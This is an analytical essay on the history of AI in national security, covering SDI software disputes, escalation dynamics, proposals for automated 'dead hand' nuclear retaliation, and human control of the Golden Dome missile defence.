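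Statisticians ended up doing most of the forecasting. Slides from Parus Analytics, Schrodt's consulting firm, describe the Political Instability Task Force, a US government project whose forecasts have been in use since about 2005. It estimates the probability that a country will become unstable within two years, mainly with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The project has collected 2,700 variables, but only a few turned out to matter. On a measure of accuracy called AUC, it scores roughly 80%, which means that when one compares a random country that became unstable with a random one that did not, the model gave the first a higher risk about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

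That is a good result on an easier question than the one Majeski asked. A model can rank countries by risk without explaining why any leader acts, but advice on how to prevent a war needs a causal account. Brookings' *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020) urged policymakers to be cautious about AI that predicts social behaviour in national security, partly because it is hard to know which data matter and whether events have any causal structure. Schrodt's 1987 chapter tried to recognise patterns in sequences of events, and another set of slides from Parus Analytics concedes that about thirty years of work on that approach had little success. The slides leave open whether the patterns are real, and suggest that the only way to find out is to train a machine to recognise them.

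In 1995 Schrodt set his field five "grand challenges". By 2004 it had met one, real-time forecasting, and made some progress on another, simulating international behaviour. The other three had stalled because computers could not understand text well enough. Large language models have largely removed that obstacle. The models in Payne's war games took their briefings as ordinary prose, which no one had to code first. But language models also make it much less informative to test whether a program can reproduce a famous decision. ROSTOW contained only the information about 1961 that its developers had entered, whereas a language model has probably been trained on accounts of how the Vietnam War ended. It may be recalling the decision, so a fair test has to use events that have not happened yet.

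## Missile defence and decisions too fast for people

Schrodt's forecasting program could run slowly on an Apple II because nobody was waiting for its answer. Cimbala's own chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and SDI: Corollaries or Compatriots?", concerns decisions that leaders might have to make in seconds. Mallery summarises the argument in a few lines. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. During a nuclear attack, leaders have only seconds or minutes to choose an action and weigh its consequences.
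2. The command and control system is vulnerable, so leaders who wait may lose the means to give orders.
3. People cannot assess an attack and work out a limited reply that quickly.
4. Leaders must therefore either order full-scale retaliation or let AI systems assess the attack, select a measured reply and launch it.
5. Flexible response can therefore survive only if leaders rely on AI.

Mallery does not state the third step, but the argument depends on it. Someone who accepts the reasoning could respond by building the AI, by protecting the command system so that the second step no longer holds, or by giving up flexible response. Mallery does not report which of these Cimbala preferred, so his summary is not evidence that Cimbala wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons.

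The second step had good support at the time. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Gozzo, 1985), an Air Force captain's thesis, traced the weakness to the 1950s, when the United States gave its command posts little protection because they would have nothing to do after launching their missiles. The 1960s policy of limited attacks required leaders and communications that could survive, but the government adapted the old system instead of designing a new one. In the 1980s the government still relied heavily on commercial telephone lines.

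Gozzo also interviewed Defense Department staff, who thought SDI would inevitably use AI. They expected expert systems to help with jobs such as classifying what the sensors detected and allocating weapons. She warned that these were opinions. She had interviewed only people inside the department because she expected them to be more willing to talk.

### What battle management had to do

The SDI Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, appointed a panel of computer scientists and engineers, the Eastport Study Group, to study the computing problem. The panel's report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), divided a missile's flight into three main phases. During the boost phase, which lasts several minutes, the missile is bright, large and fragile, and one hit destroys all of its ten or so warheads. The missile then releases the warheads, probably along with decoys, and they coast through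 space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the last phase, air resistance separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, but by then the defence may have only 40 seconds left.

The panel assumed that an orbiting weapon could reach about 2,000 kilometres, so each platform covered roughly 2.5% of the Earth's surface. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only that share of the orbiting weapons could fire at them during the boost phase. The software would have to find the few platforms within range, assign targets to them, check for hits and pass any surviving missiles on to the next layer of the defence. Gozzo estimated that the necessary programs would need nearly ten million lines of code.

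### The dispute over the software

David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft, resigned from the panel in June 1985. In the essays that accompanied his resignation, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the program. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change both on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Military software usually became reliable through repairs in the field, and Parnas recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter and debugging notes written on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile attack would be over before anyone could repair the software.

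Parnas did not expect AI to solve SDI's problems. Like Mallery, he thought that adding rules case by case made a program unpredictable. Expert systems also need experts, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Mathematical proof would not help either, because SDI had no reliable specification to check the program against.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the critics were speaking beyond their competence. In a letter of July 1985, McCarthy (1985) pointed to the program AT&T had installed for electronic telephone switching. It had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and it had worked from the start. He thought engineers could prove parts of the SDI program correct and test the whole in simulated battles harsher than a real one. His example refutes the claim that a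 program of SDI's size cannot be reliable. It is weaker against Parnas's other points, because telephone callers do not try to defeat the exchange, and a simulated battle includes only the decoys its programmers thought of.

Four computer scientists debated the question at MIT that autumn. Jonathan Jacky, who opposed the use of AI in weapons, reported the debate for the newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Jacky (2023) recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the national press also covered it. Bowyer summarises a surviving recording in *Video Review*. Parnas said it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". Joseph Weizenbaum supported him, arguing that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications cannot be known in advance. Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who had stayed on the panel, argued the other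 side. Seitz maintained that feasibility depended on how engineers arranged the whole system.

That was also the panel's main conclusion. The panel agreed with Parnas that software was the hardest part of strategic defence, and it criticised contractors for designing the weapons and sensors first and treating the software as an extra worth less than 5% of the cost. It proposed groups of satellites that could fight with little central direction. It estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20% in some cases and caused many of the difficulties in testing. Engineers could test one loosely connected group and infer how the rest would perform, much as planners do with offensive missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners expect about 80% to do so in a war.

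The inference works for missiles because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's, but satellites that run the same program share its errors. If the program misidentifies a new kind of decoy, every group of satellites will do the same, and a thousand successful tests against the old decoys will not have revealed the error. The panel's design would limit the damage from a broken link or a lost satellite, but it does little to address Parnas's objection that the enemy chooses the conditions.

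The two sides were also judging the software by different standards. Parnas started from Reagan's call to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which would require a nearly perfect shield. The panel did not expect early deployments to be near-perfect and wanted a defence that would leave a Soviet planner unsure whether an attack would succeed. A system that stopped half the warheads might do that. Parnas was probably right about the shield, and the panel may have been right about the more modest aim. Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, also doubted that reliable software was possible. Cohen and Seitz (1986) answered him and Parnas together in *Star Wars Software*, writing that proposing national policy had been outside the panel's remit. But nobody can judge whether software is reliable enough without knowing what the policy demands of it.

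The United States never built SDI, so it was never tested in an attack. The stricter standard applies to Cimbala's argument, because a defence that misses half its targets may still be worth having, but a program that chooses a nuclear retaliation has to judge the attack correctly the first time.

### When the machine works as intended

Mallery argued that automated decision-makers could destabilise relations between states even if each worked exactly as its owner intended. He borrowed the concept of gain from control theory, where it means how strongly a system amplifies a disturbance. In a crisis, it is how strongly one state's reply amplifies the other's move. He reasoned that shorter reaction times let actions and reactions follow each other faster, which raises the gain and makes a small disturbance more likely to grow out of control. Only a new mechanism that damped the exchange could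 prevent this.

An invented example shows why speed matters. Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one that is 20% stronger. If each reply takes ten minutes, the sixth reply, after an hour, is about three times as strong as the original move. If each reply takes one minute, the sixtieth reply, also after an hour, would be more than 50,000 times as strong. Both sides would have run out of steps short of all-out war long before then.

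If each side instead answers with a move 20% weaker than the last, a gain of 0.8, six replies shrink the disturbance to about a quarter of its size and sixty shrink it to almost nothing, so faster replies end the crisis sooner. Mallery's claim that speed raises gain is therefore too simple, because speed alone only determines how quickly an exchange grows or fades. He must also assume that leaders or machines reply more strongly when they have less time. This is plausible if leaders fear that they will get no second chance, and both superpowers had grounds for that fear because their command systems were vulnerable.

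Mallery's evidence came from the stock market, where the trading programs of the 1980s each served their owners well but together made the market more volatile. The programs responded to the speed of a price movement as well as its direction. When a price began to fall faster, each program sold to get ahead of the fall, and the selling made it faster still. The programs could not recognise an absurd price because they had no common sense. Mallery expected cleverer programs to exploit them by starting a false trend, waiting for the simpler programs to join in, and profiting from the swing.

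Falling share prices also limit the damage, because buyers return once shares are cheap enough. Mallery described a similar brake in currency markets, where money leaves a country with low interest rates until its currency has fallen far enough to slow the outflow. He found no clear equivalent in international security. When one army mobilises, standing down becomes more dangerous for the other side.

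Stock exchanges have since begun to halt trading automatically when prices drop too far. The halt works because an exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it. No one has that authority over two governments in a nuclear crisis, so the governments would have to agree on a pause in advance and trust each other to keep to it.

### Whether a stronger command system would help

Cimbala's argument depends heavily on the vulnerability of the command system. If leaders and their communications could survive a first strike, the leaders could wait, find out what the attack had destroyed and then choose a limited reply themselves. AI would not remove the vulnerability, because it would rely on the same sensors and communication lines. Its only advantage would be finishing its work before the missiles arrived.

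Horowitz (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about today's nuclear powers. He judges that states are less likely to adopt AI in ways that cause escalation at machine speed if they are confident their forces could survive an attack and strike back. He holds this view provisionally because states have had little experience with such systems.

Cimbala (2022) argues in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* that survivability is harder to achieve than it was during the Cold War. Arsenals then had so many spare weapons that fairly simple warning and command arrangements were enough. Smaller arsenals have fewer spare weapons, and an intruder in a computer network can corrupt the information leaders rely on without damaging any bunkers.

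A stronger command system would also give missile defence no more time, because the boost phase lasts only minutes however safe the president is. The Eastport Study Group therefore wrote that people must control offensive forces but that a purely defensive force might not need the same degree of control. It added that better sensors could give leaders more time to decide, since detecting an attack early does not oblige anyone to respond automatically. Cimbala's dilemma, as Mallery reports it, is about retaliation, where waiting is at least possible.

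### A "dead hand" for the United States

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), who both taught nuclear strategy to military officers, revived the argument in August 2019. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, they proposed that the United States consider an automated system for nuclear retaliation. They pointed out that a Soviet bomber took hours to reach the United States, a land-based missile about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15. Hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. There might no longer be enough time to detect an attack, decide how to respond and issue orders.

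Under their proposal, the president would choose a response to each kind of attack in advance. AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. One advantage over the machine in Mallery's summary of Cimbala is that the president could spend months discussing the choices with advisers. But the president would have to foresee the attacks, and a list of approved responses is as brittle as any other set of rules. Lowther and McGiffin themselves expected AI to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They noted that a program can't learn to fight a nuclear war through repeated practice, as it can learn to play the board game Go.

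One reply in War on the Rocks called the idea "a recipe for disaster" that rested on an unrealistic view of the threat and too much faith in automation. Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had attacked a straw man. AI had been one of four options, alongside pre-emption, putting adversaries under equal time pressure, and building forces better able to survive a first strike. The last might mean moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways, and would mean accepting many American deaths before retaliating. He added that people also make mistakes under stress, and that the country had avoided nuclear accidents through layers of safeguards, which an AI system would also need. The comparison with human error is fair, but each layer of safeguards takes time, and the proposal was meant to save time.

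The obvious precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system that gave the article its title. Lowther and McGiffin quote a description of it as "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders had activated it, and report that Russia is believed to still operate it. According to another War on the Rocks article, however, if Perimeter detected an attack and lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer, so the final act was still left to a person.

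In a 2022 article, Cimbala gave reasons to distrust any such system in a crisis. He wrote that successful crisis management requires less time pressure, so that leaders do not take a provocative step merely because they believe they have run out of time. In July 1914, governments in Berlin, Vienna and Saint Petersburg convinced themselves that only prompt mobilisation could save them from defeat. Time pressure also raises the risk of missing a real attack or detecting one that is not happening. Warning networks learn what other countries' forces normally do, but in a crisis those forces behave abnormally.

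The effect on false alarms could be large. If a system judges one ambiguous signal a day and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, it will raise a false alarm about every 27 years on average. If a crisis brings 50 such signals a day and makes the system ten times as likely to misjudge each one, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 5% a day. The alarm may pass without a launch if a person is in command, but a system that launches on its own assessment would start a war.

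The main discussion in Cimbala's 2022 article mentions AI only as one of the tools that supply leaders with information. His emphasis on slowing decisions down is hard to reconcile with the automated option in the 1987 dilemma, but it does not show what he thought of that option at the time.

### Human control and Golden Dome

No American official has adopted Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as policy. Air Force and Space Force officials quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* want AI to speed up decisions and the delivery of orders, but insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) also concludes that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably bring more risk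 than benefit, but he wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises escalate.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, 2026). Writing in *War on the Rocks* two years after they first urged such commitments, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called the progress modest and the Chinese statement a valuable first step. A binding treaty looks unlikely. Lin, who had doubted SDI's software forty years before, expects that even highly intrusive inspections could not reliably verify limits on nuclear AI (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025).

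The promise also covers only the decision itself. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists decision-making as one of five functions of nuclear command, along with managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation and directing the forces. The promise leaves room for AI in the other four. If a machine assesses the attack and recommends a reply, a president with six minutes has to approve or refuse based on the machine's assessment. This satisfies the human-in-the-loop rule, which requires a person to approve an action before a machine carries it out, but the person has little basis for refusing.

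Missile defence makes the rule harder to keep. On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to develop options for defending the American homeland against missiles, a programme now called Golden Dome. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the first large-scale tests concentrated on software and command and control, which suggests that the programme's managers have accepted the Eastport Study Group's main lesson. In November 2026 the deputy director said work was continuing despite a stopgap federal budget, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

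General Michael Guetlein, who manages Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would become more automated as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, conclude in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026) that a large attack would leave no time for a person to decide on each shot. Guetlein's plan follows from the physics of the boost phase, but it allows the most automation during a crisis, when Cimbala expects warning systems to make the most mistakes. A mistaken interception would do far less harm than a mistaken retaliation, but it could still be serious, for example if the defence destroyed a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite.

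Golden Dome could also lead Russia and China to make launch decisions faster. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, an analysis published by the US Air Force's Air University, warns that the system may undermine the mutual vulnerability that deterrence between major powers depends on. A government that doubts its missiles would get through after an American first strike has a reason to launch them sooner. If Horowitz is right, it is also more likely to let AI speed up the launch.
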